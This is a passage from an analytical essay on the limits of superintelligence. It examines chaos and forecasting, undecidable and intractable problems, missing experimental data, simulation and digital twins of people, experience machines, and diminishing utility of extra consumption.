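Few defenders of the idea take it literally. In the forum discussion *Against Intelligence*, one of them agrees that "superintelligence is not literally omnipotence" but complains that the critic has gone too far the other way. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* concedes that intelligence cannot be infinite and that no mind could solve every conceivable problem, but argues that a machine could be dangerous without godlike ability if it could easily solve a fairly short list of problems that people can't. Likewise, a system that could cure most diseases and design cheap power stations would be worth an enormous amount even if it could do nothing else that people can't.

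Kelly asked what evidence there is that humans are not already close to the maximum possible intelligence. The essay replies that biology constrains the human brain. A larger brain would have trouble fitting through the birth canal and would use more energy. Smaller neurons would allow denser circuits, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random. Evolution also shaped the brain for surviving and getting along in groups, which sometimes rewards being likeable over being right. It would be a strange coincidence if a process under all these constraints had produced the best mind that physics allows. The essay also mentions Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence, a mind that thinks much as people do but many times faster. The reply is convincing, but it doesn't establish how far above human intelligence the maximum lies or how much power the extra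 intelligence would bring.

Critics also have a poor record of predicting what machines will never do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone, because playing at that level would take general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without general intelligence, and it could do nothing except play chess. This is a reason to doubt claims that AI will never perform a particular task. It is equally a reason to doubt that a machine will master everything once it masters something hard.

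Optimists have also made wrong predictions. *Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. Failed predictions on both sides justify wide uncertainty about what AI will do and when. But Hofstadter's limit was based on a guess about what chess requires, while some other limits follow from proofs or physical laws, so the failed predictions don't justify assuming that AI will overcome every remaining limit.

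### Who has to prove what

Deutsch told Patel that a claim that something is impossible makes sense only with an explanation of why. His example is that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them. Mathematicians accept this because they have an argument for it, not because they think it arrogant to hope for more.

That rule is sensible for claims about what physics forbids, but not for claims about what a particular machine would achieve. The known laws of physics allow both an AI system that cures every cancer within a year of starting work and one that tries and fails. Anyone who predicts the cure has to say what the system would need to find out, which experiments would reveal it, how long they would take and who would supply the laboratories. Denain and Ho asked for much the same thing when they complained that nobody had worked out how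 long a Dyson sphere would take to build. A critic who predicts failure has to be equally specific. If neither can give such an account, nobody knows whether the system would succeed.

The word "anything" makes the claim much harder to defend, because a single exception would refute it and physics already rules out some tasks. Even if the claim is restricted to what physics permits, its defenders must still show that the knowledge, materials and time would be available for every remaining task. No observation of existing AI systems could show that, because success on any number of tasks does not prove that the others can be done.

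How much proof to demand also depends on what someone plans to do with the answer. An engineer designing safeguards has good reason to assume that a system may be more capable than the evidence shows, since underestimating it could be disastrous. Someone relying on the system's future achievements has reason to guard against overestimating it. Schmidt's case for building data centres now and leaving the climate to AGI works only if AGI does solve the problem, in time and at a price people will pay, so a lack of proof that it can't is not enough to support his case.

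## Tasks on which more intelligence stops helping

A machine can do a task better than people only if better performance is possible. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page by the research group AI Impacts, calls the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance "headroom" and compares three games. In tic-tac-toe, any careful child can force a draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against one. Chess had plenty of headroom, and computers have played better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before coming back, because its path is too sensitive to tiny errors.

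A task can leave little room for improvement either because people already do it almost perfectly or because nobody can do it well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, examine the second kind. They imagine a mind with as much memory and computing power as physics allows. Any limit on that mind's performance also applies to every machine that anyone could build.

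The limit on what intelligence can achieve can also depend on the starting position. In a forum discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter pointed out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who began with enough extra stones. Another replied that people are giving AI systems as many starting advantages as they can.

### Chaos and the length of a forecast

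In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. For such a mind, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson answer that no real mind could know the starting positions exactly. Every instrument has finite precision, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can fix a particle's position and speed together. These errors usually don't matter, but in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by δ₀, the error after a time t is about

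δ₀·e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, which happens after

T = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀) = D·log₂(Δ/δ₀),

where D is the time an error takes to double. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, doubling times to the forecast. Measuring a million times more precisely adds about 20. Heninger and Johnson call these "logarithmic returns".

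*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a frictionless table on which a ball bounces between three round bumpers, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres apart. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave at different angles, and the distance between them grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimetres within 12 bounces, enough for the ball to miss the next bumper. A player who could place the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre could foresee about six bounces. Placing it 10,000 times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, would let the player foresee fewer than six more bounces.

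Better methods can still get more out of the same data. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems, and the best predictions stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold, so an error grows about 26-billion-fold over two dozen of them. A forecast that long needs starting data correct to about ten digits. Computer-generated data can be that precise, unlike measurements of a storm.

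Chaos also leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but the average rainfall for the month is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, which makes even averages hard to forecast.

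### The limits of weather forecasting

AI has already improved weather forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its first machine-learning system into regular service in February 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the system's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the centre's physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. Longer forecasts remain poor. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) describes an international competition for machine-learning forecasts two to six weeks ahead. After the first two rounds, ECMWF reported that it was still hard to forecast three to four weeks ahead more accurately than by quoting the usual weather for the time of year.

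The formula above may overstate how far ahead weather can be forecast. It implies that exponentially better measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely, but in the atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error in the large weather systems spoils a forecast in five days, an error half that size takes 2.5 days longer, one half as large again takes another 1.25 days, and so on. The forecast then never reaches ten days, however small the initial error. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes a fixed horizon of this kind, which no reduction in the initial uncertainty can extend.

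In 2026, Selz and Craig tested the idea in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* by cutting the initial error in a physics-based model by up to 1,000-fold. The gains shrank once the error fell below a tenth of its present size, and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. If errors had kept doubling about once a day, the 1,000-fold cut would have added at least ten days. The exact limit depends on how much error a user will tolerate, and all the runs started from the same date in June 2021.

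Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute the two-week limit. Using GraphCast, an AI weather model, they adjusted the starting conditions of 732 forecasts for 2020 until the forecasts matched the later weather as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the normal errors in weather data, yet they cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days.

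Vonich and Hakim made these forecasts with hindsight, using the known outcome to choose the starting conditions. They say that nobody yet knows how to find such conditions in real time. Part of the improvement came from cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes. At four days, the new starting conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 62 percent, but reduced the error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21 percent. Another reason for caution is that none of the AI models Selz and Craig tested, including GraphCast, reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. If Vonich and Hakim are right, useful forecasts could in principle reach about four weeks ahead, roughly twice the limit that most meteorologists accept. That would help farmers and power companies, but it still wouldn't make next year's weather predictable.

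### Steering a system without predicting it

Many readers of the pinball argument accepted the mathematics but rejected the conclusion. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. They rarely let it bounce among the bumpers, so they don't need to predict what it would do there. Heninger acknowledges this but still concludes that chaos limits how good a player can be. In the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter replied that professionals can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they get tired.

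Fast corrections can also replace foresight. To predict 12 bounces, a player has to limit the starting error to one part in 244 million of the error tolerable at the end. A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would only have to keep the error to a fifth of the tolerable error each time. Magnetic controls in experimental fusion reactors similarly hold a turbulent plasma in place by reacting quickly. Where control is impossible, people can often limit the damage. Nobody can forecast a hurricane months ahead, but a government can stop subsidising insurance for houses on exposed coasts.

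Some commenters on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Others replied that the controller has to keep measuring and pushing, since the system drifts away from the plan as soon as the controller stops. A rival with faster reactions could also cancel each push. AI Impacts similarly says that people can influence the weather by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their methods every day.

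These replies show that chaos does not set a general limit on what an intelligent agent can achieve, because most goals don't depend on predicting a chaotic system in detail. But steering such a system has its own requirements. To choose the weather in London, for example, an AI system would need instruments and machinery over a large part of the planet, and permission to use them.

Unpredictability might still make intelligence less useful for long-term goals. AI Impacts discusses an argument of this kind by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, and infer that intelligence matters more in jobs with short time horizons. AI Impacts is not convinced, since people may become chief executives for other qualities, such as charisma.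 Finding good rules of thumb for an unpredictable world also takes intelligence.

### Problems that are too hard for any computer

Some problems, which computer scientists call undecidable, have no general solution. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever and runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop. The checker would be wrong about that program, however intelligent the checker's designer was.

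A later result, Rice's theorem, extends this to almost every question about what programs do. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still understand particular programs. For example, engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Raye therefore goes too far in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* by concluding that one superintelligence could find out what another would do only by simulating it. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) combines undecidability with chaos and argues that no algorithmic agent can, in general, compute how far ahead it can predict. This limit matters less in practice than it sounds, because a weather service can estimate how far ahead its forecasts are reliable by checking its past ones.

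Other problems are solvable in principle but take too long. A delivery driver who wants the shortest route through 60 towns has about 7 × 10^79 routes to choose from, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods avoid checking every route, but with the fastest known method that guarantees the shortest route in every case, each additional town roughly doubles the work. A computer 1,000 times faster can therefore handle only about ten more towns in the same time. Greater precision brings a similarly small gain in predicting a chaotic system. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for problems like the driver's, though nobody has proved it.

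The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues that we can infer little from results like these about how powerful AI could become. They describe the worst case, but most real cases are easier. They concern exact answers, but a nearly perfect answer is usually good enough. They also treat a program that takes a second and one that takes a year as equivalent if their running times grow at the same rate with problem size. An agent can often replace a hard problem with an easier one that serves the same purpose. A small advantage can also be decisive if it applies many times. Someone with a 55 percent chance of winning each of a thousand equal, even-money bets has about a 99.9 percent chance of finishing ahead.

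Route planning supports Gwern's point about approximation. Using ordinary software, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun has found a route through 1.9 million of the world's towns and cities that is at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. So worst-case difficulty would hardly hinder a superintelligence that planned deliveries. But a superintelligence could shorten this route by at most another 0.05 percent.

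Approximation doesn't always work. Cryptographers design codes so that typical cases are hard as well as the worst ones, and a nearly correct key doesn't decrypt the message. If an ordinary computer tried every possible 256-bit key, and each guess used only the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature, the search would use the Sun's whole output for about 3 × 10^22 years. A mathematical shortcut might exist, and an attacker could also steal the key or trick someone into revealing it. Gwern's argument depends on the agent being free to choose a different problem in this way, so it is strong as a warning about AI's power but gives much less support to the claim that a superintelligence could solve any problem.

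### Answers that need new data

More intelligence doesn't help when data is missing, since even an easy calculation is impossible without the necessary numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposes thinking about intelligence as economists think about land or labour, by asking how much a little more of it adds to a task when everything else stays the same. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence". An extra farm worker, for example, adds a lot to the harvest if there is spare land and very little if there isn't. Amodei lists several things that could limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the physical world, missing data, chaos, laws and customs, and the laws of physics.

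Amodei's example of missing data is particle physics. Physicists have plenty of theories about what lies beyond the known particles, but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might design a larger accelerator and speed up its construction, but he doubts it could do much better than today's physicists with the existing data.

Medicine has the same problem, and intelligence can solve part of it. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

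n ≈ 16 / d²,

where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.1 needs 1,600 patients in each group, while a strong one with a d of 0.5 needs only 64. Amodei makes a similar point, that trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work. An AI system that designed better drugs would therefore shorten the trials as well as the search.

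Other parts of a trial are harder to shrink. If nobody in a group of n patients has a particular side effect, doctors can be 95 percent sure only that its true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a drug kills fewer than 1 in 10,000 people therefore takes about 30,000 patients, however good the drug is. Showing that it still works after ten years takes ten years, unless an earlier sign, such as a blood test result, reliably predicts the outcome. A superintelligence might find such a sign, but someone would have to check it against patients whose outcomes were already known.

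Reading more records cannot always replace an experiment. Observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone therapy after menopause, and many doctors concluded that the hormones protected the heart. In 2002, a large American trial that assigned the treatment at random found slightly more heart disease among the women given hormones. Women who chose the treatment had differed from other women in ways the earlier studies had not fully accounted for. Raye notes that no amount of observational data can answer some causal questions, and that most of the past has left no record.

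People may still be far from using all the data they have. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, learned from protein structures that laboratories had published over several decades, and it now predicts in minutes a structure that could once take a researcher years to determine. It needed that laboratory work, but it also found a pattern in the data that no person had been able to use.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by inventing experiments that need no animals or patients. He also expects AI to far exceed human experts in most fields, yet he predicts that it could speed up biology about tenfold, compressing 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. If a lack of intelligence were all that slowed biology, copies of such a system could speed it up far more.

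### What the results of 2025 and 2026 show

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and computers can check many proofs, so it should be one of the last fields where AI runs out of room to improve. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems published by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the set appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, and it then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch had meanwhile corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but that can't account for a rise of more than 90 percentage points. The result shows that machines can match specialists on very hard questions, but the test can't measure how far machines might surpass them because scores stop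 at 100 percent.

New theorems are better evidence on that point. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). If most of the manuscripts are correct, a great deal of mathematics was within reach that people had not yet found. But a collection of successes doesn't show which problems the model failed to solve, and proving more theorems would not make undecidable problems decidable.

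Forecasting tournaments test judgement about events whose outcomes nobody can calculate. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in such tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, and the trend suggested that AI would catch up in late 2026.

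Nobody knows how much better than the superforecasters it is possible to do. If every event in the tournament had a true probability of either 9 or 91 percent, even someone who knew those probabilities exactly would score about 0.082, and the best humans would already have no room to improve. If better analysis could have settled most of the questions in advance, much better scores would be possible. An AI system that clearly beat the superforecasters would prove that some improvement is possible, but if it only equalled them, it might have reached a limit of the task or only of its own ability.

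AI has already surpassed expert humans at some kinds of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Heninger and Johnson had suggested that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a superintelligence couldn't predict exactly how someone would respond. The experiment suggests that a persuader can do much better than the best humans without such predictions, by using arguments that work on many people. It doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson, because it didn't test long-term control over anyone. Donors also have limited money, and raising more of it than a canvasser does is very different from being able to persuade anybody of anything.

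In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference of one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty ranged from a modest disadvantage to a more than twofold advantage.

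That trial is the most direct evidence that good answers from a model may not lead to successful laboratory work, which also requires manual skill and time to repeat failed steps. However, it tested models from the middle of 2025, which are now well behind the best, and only as advisers to beginners. It is weak evidence about how much the same models would help an experienced biologist, and even weaker evidence about a superintelligence with its own robotic laboratory. Such a system could overcome the lack of manual skill, but it would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

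## Whether simulating something well enough can replace it

A system that has to wait for cells to grow could try simulating them instead. People who expect AI to overcome every shortage often argue this way, saying that a system can compute whatever it can't obtain. This argument combines three separate claims. A simulation might replace an experiment, a simulated person might replace the real person's work, and a simulated experience might replace the real thing. Every simulation leaves something out, so each claim depends on what the user needs. For example, a flight simulator is good enough for training a pilot, even though it can't carry passengers to a destination.

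### Universal simulation and its cost

The best theoretical support for replacing experiments with simulations comes from Deutsch (1985), *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. His principle is that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, meaning that some program would make the computer give the same results as the system, with the same probabilities, in every possible test. The physicist Stephen Wolfram published a similar statement the same year, which is quoted in the encyclopedia article *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*. Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle, but left open whether everything in nature obeys it.

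The principle says nothing about cost. It requires only that a suitable program exist, however long the program runs and however much memory it needs. Take particles that each have two possible states, such as spin up and spin down. An exact description of one particle takes two numbers, two particles take four, and each further particle doubles the list. For 300 particles, the list has

2^300 ≈ 2 × 10^90

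numbers. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to store 20 billion of them.

An ordinary computer would need those resources, but Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer, which could hold the same state in 300 two-state elements of its own, plus more to correct errors. Measuring those elements gives only 300 yes-or-no results per run, much as measuring the real particles would. Nobody has derived from the laws of physics a version of the principle that guarantees everything can be simulated efficiently.

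Deutsch also points out that some simulated experiments would be useless. A computer can't measure the strength of a force by simulating it, because the programmer needs to know the strength to write the program. Many practical experiments have the same problem. To simulate a new drug's side effects, a programmer would need to know which molecules in the body the drug binds to, and discovering that is often the reason for running a trial.

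### What approximation recovers

Scientists rarely need the exact state. A water molecule has ten electrons, and each electron's position takes three coordinates. With only ten grid points per coordinate, an exact description needs 10^30 numbers. Density functional theory, the standard method in computational chemistry, uses the overall density of electrons at each point, which needs only 1,000 numbers on the same grid. The density in principle determines the molecule's lowest energy exactly, but nobody knows the full formula, so chemists use approximations.

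Those approximations are good enough to search for new materials. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found about 380,000 crystals that should be stable. The system's energy predictions were within about 0.01 electronvolts per atom of the values density functional theory would give. But in an earlier comparison, such calculations typically differed from laboratory measurements by about 0.1 electronvolts per atom, partly because the measurements disagreed with one another. So a model can closely reproduce the standard calculation and still be wrong about the material.

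In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory had made 41 of the 58 predicted compounds it attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases the calculations had assumed each element kept to its own positions in the crystal, but the real product was probably a known compound in which the elements shared positions.

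Protein structure is a more successful case. In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold's typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about a tenth of a nanometre, less than the width of a carbon atom. AlphaFold predicts the structure without simulating how the protein folds. Thomas Terwilliger and his colleagues later compared its predictions with experimental data and found that even its highest-confidence predictions had errors about twice as large as those of good experimental structures. Around 10 percent of these high-confidence predictions had errors large enough to mislead someone designing a drug. Knowing a protein's correct shape also isn't enough to tell whether a drug that fits it will be safe.

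A simulation can save a lot of laboratory work without replacing the laboratory. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 candidate drugs work, and that a simulation passes 90 percent of those that work and 1 percent of those that don't. It passes 90 working drugs and 999 others. The laboratory then has 1,089 candidates to test instead of 100,000, but only about one in 12 of them works, so nobody could safely skip the tests.

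### Systems with no shortcut

Even a correct simulation can be slower than the thing it simulates. Astronomers can use a formula to calculate where a planet will be in a hundred years without working through every day in between. Wolfram argues that many systems have no such shortcut, and that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to go through all their steps. He calls this computational irreducibility.

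His best-known example, Rule 30, acts on a row of black and white cells. At each step, each cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces a central column that looks random. Nobody has found a way to get the millionth colour in that column without doing roughly the work of a million steps, or proved that no such shortcut exists. Wolfram has offered a prize for settling the question.

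Irreducibility doesn't prevent simulation, and a computer can still finish before the real process if its steps are faster than nature's, but they often aren't when it has to simulate the motions of atoms. An ordinary graphics processor can simulate roughly a microsecond of a small protein's motion per day, so simulating one second would take about 2,700 years. Purpose-built machines are about 200 times faster and would still need more than a decade. Growing real cells is much quicker than simulating them at that level of detail. Simulations of whole cells or climates save time only by leaving out detail, which works if the detail averages out. For example, the pressure of a gas is easy to calculate without tracking its molecules.

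### Simulated people

Copying a person by simulating their brain runs into the same problem. Heninger and Johnson explain that a practical model would have to reduce each neuron to a few variables. If neurons behave chaotically, such a simple model may be inadequate, and the simulation would then have to include proteins or even atoms.

Researchers currently simulate individuals by giving a language model a record of what someone has said and asking it to answer as that person would, without modeling the brain. The most thorough test of such "digital twins" is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, who each spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, then answered surveys and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, the participants answered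 the same questions again so that the researchers could measure how consistent their answers were. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the participants without seeing the answers it has to predict.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
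| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations gets two thirds of the way from guessing the most common answer to matching people's answers as well as people match their own. An often-quoted figure of 85 percent comes from an earlier version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by people's own consistency. The same calculation now gives 92 percent.

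In the economic games, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the sample average every time. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulation was off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.28 for guessing the sample average. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to whichever choice would earn them the most money.

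Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using questions further removed from the record. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. On a scale where random answers scored 0.629, the twins scored 0.748 and simulations given only demographic facts scored 0.746. The average correlation between twin and person was 0.20, so the twins accounted for about 4 percent of the differences between people. Most of the tests used GPT-4.1, now an old model, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. This suggests the choice of questions explains much of the gap between the two studies. A better summary of the record can also help, and in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) one raised exact matches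 from about 57 to 62 percent in one wave of testing.

Low average error can also hide a failure to capture individuals, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found in a test of personality questionnaires. Wang, Hunt and colleagues explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) that shuffling the twins' answers among the people they represent would leave every average unchanged, but the answers would no longer reveal anything about individuals. Wang and colleagues found that twins often reproduced average effects but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a study needed.

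Behaviour is harder to predict than opinions. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Most models scored below 40 percent at predicting yes-or-no actions, such as liking or sharing a video, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The simulated users were more active, more polite and more alike than the real ones.

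### Whether a copy can do the person's work

A copy has a better chance of passing in a conversation. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI imitation of one of the researchers from ten years of private messages. The researcher's friends and colleagues chatted by text with two hidden partners and had to pick which one was the researcher. They chose the AI over a human friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and the researcher over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules made imitation easier, because each chat lasted at most ten minutes, stuck to a set topic such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and excluded questions about shared memories.

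None of these experiments tested whether a copy could do the person's job, and for most jobs resembling that person doesn't matter. AGI could do a company's accounts without simulating its accountant, and the company wouldn't want it to reproduce the accountant's mistakes.

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) discusses "manager clones" that would copy a manager's decisions, voice and style. When colleagues need to know what an absent manager would think about a routine question, a clone's good guess may be enough. But a budget approval counts only if it comes from someone with the authority to give it, and even an exact copy would have that authority only if the company granted it. *From Role to Person* (2026) proposes a narrower role, in which a twin represents an absent colleague but never impersonates them or commits to anything on their behalf.

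### Storms and experience machines

A simulation can supply a good whose value lies in information, but not one whose value lies in a physical effect on the body. A simulated calculator really does add, and a game of chess on a screen is a real game of chess, but a simulated meal feeds nobody and a simulated radiator leaves the room cold. The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. He was arguing that a program that simulates understanding doesn't thereby understand. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but his example is easier to accept when applied to goods.

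That leaves experiences, which a machine might produce by acting on the brain directly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted while they floated in a tank, unaware that it wasn't real. He expected most people to refuse. He argued that they want to do things as well as experience doing them, and that they want to be a certain kind of person. He also objected that the machine offers "no actual contact with any deeper reality" (quoted in the forum discussion *Robert Nozick's Experience Machine*, 2020). If he is right, even a perfect simulation of a good life lacks something people value.

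People do refuse, but perhaps for other reasons. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the story. In the version that The Chronicle of Higher Education retells, a man in sunglasses turns up one Saturday morning, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put the choice to 72 American students and told them different things about the real life waiting for them:

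- With no information about it, 54 percent chose to leave the machine.
- If they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent chose to leave.
- If they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half chose to leave.

The Monaco result is the most revealing because half the students chose to stay even though leaving offered both reality and great wealth. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer what they already have, and concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is not evidence that people value reality. Another explanation is that leaving would mean losing everyone they knew. Each version had only about 24 students, so small differences between the groups mean little.

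The philosopher Dan Weijers tried to remove these influences. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, only 16 percent of 79 people said they would enter Nozick's original machine. Weijers asked another 82 people about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. Since Boris is used to both lives, neither is the status quo. Of these 82 people, 54.5 percent said Boris should choose the machine.

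So a large part of the resistance to Nozick's machine depends on how the question is asked. Nearly half the respondents still chose real life for Boris, even though the machine offered more enjoyment. The surveys therefore support De Brigard's claim that refusal alone proves little, but they don't show that people place no value on reality. They suggest that a simulated life would be worth much more to some people than to others.

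### The case for simulated goods

Nozick's machine deceives its users and perhaps leaves them alone with a script, but other simulations need not do either. In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live meaningful lives in them. He holds that a virtual object is a real object made of data. Users of a virtual world can know they are in one, make their own choices and meet other people. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) points to Second Life, an online world where users already find meaning and fulfilment.

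This answers much of Nozick's objection, because two friends who build a virtual city together have really cooperated and made something. It doesn't answer Searle's objection, because a storm in that city wets only virtual things and can't water a real field.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom goes further and imagines a world where technology can do all useful work. He argues that people there could still have intense pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. If he is right, a simulation could supply much of what makes life good, including challenges that serve no practical need.

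### Land, rank and regard

Some goods remain scarce no matter how good the simulation is. A virtual world can give everyone a simulated house by the sea, which may be enough for someone who wants only the view. But it can't provide land for growing wheat or physical space for a bed, and the computers that run it also take up land and use power.

Rank is scarce by definition, because a race with a million runners has one winner. A simulation could let each runner win a private race against invented rivals, which might satisfy those who only want the thrill of winning. But winning the simulated race would not mean they had beaten the other 999,999 real runners, if that was what they wanted. Inventing more kinds of contest would create more real winners, but this helps only if people care about the new contests.

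A particular person's regard is even harder to replace. A good enough imitation might satisfy customers who pay for human company and would accept any pleasant human, but a man who wants his sister's forgiveness wants it from her. If she would refuse to forgive him, an accurate simulation of her would refuse too. A simulation detailed enough to have feelings of its own might forgive him sincerely, but the forgiveness would come from someone else.

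## How much extra output is worth to those who receive it

People might gain only a limited amount from machines that could supply unlimited amounts of everything except goods that are scarce by nature, such as first place or a sister's forgiveness. A hungry person benefits greatly from a second meal but hardly at all from a thousandth. Whether infinite output would be infinitely good for people depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

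### Utility with and without a ceiling

Economists usually write the utility that a person gets from consumption c as

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ),

where ū is a constant and γ (gamma) is the θ of the earlier formula for interest rates, the speed at which an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer. Someone who becomes ten times richer gets 1/10^γ as much from an extra dollar as before, which is a tenth if γ is 1 and a hundredth if γ is 2. At exactly γ = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and ū + ln c takes its place.

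If γ is 2 and ū is 1, utility is 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is therefore 0 today. A tenfold rise in consumption brings it to 0.9, a hundredfold rise to 0.99, and an infinite rise only to 1. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, but each tenfold rise in consumption adds only 2.3.

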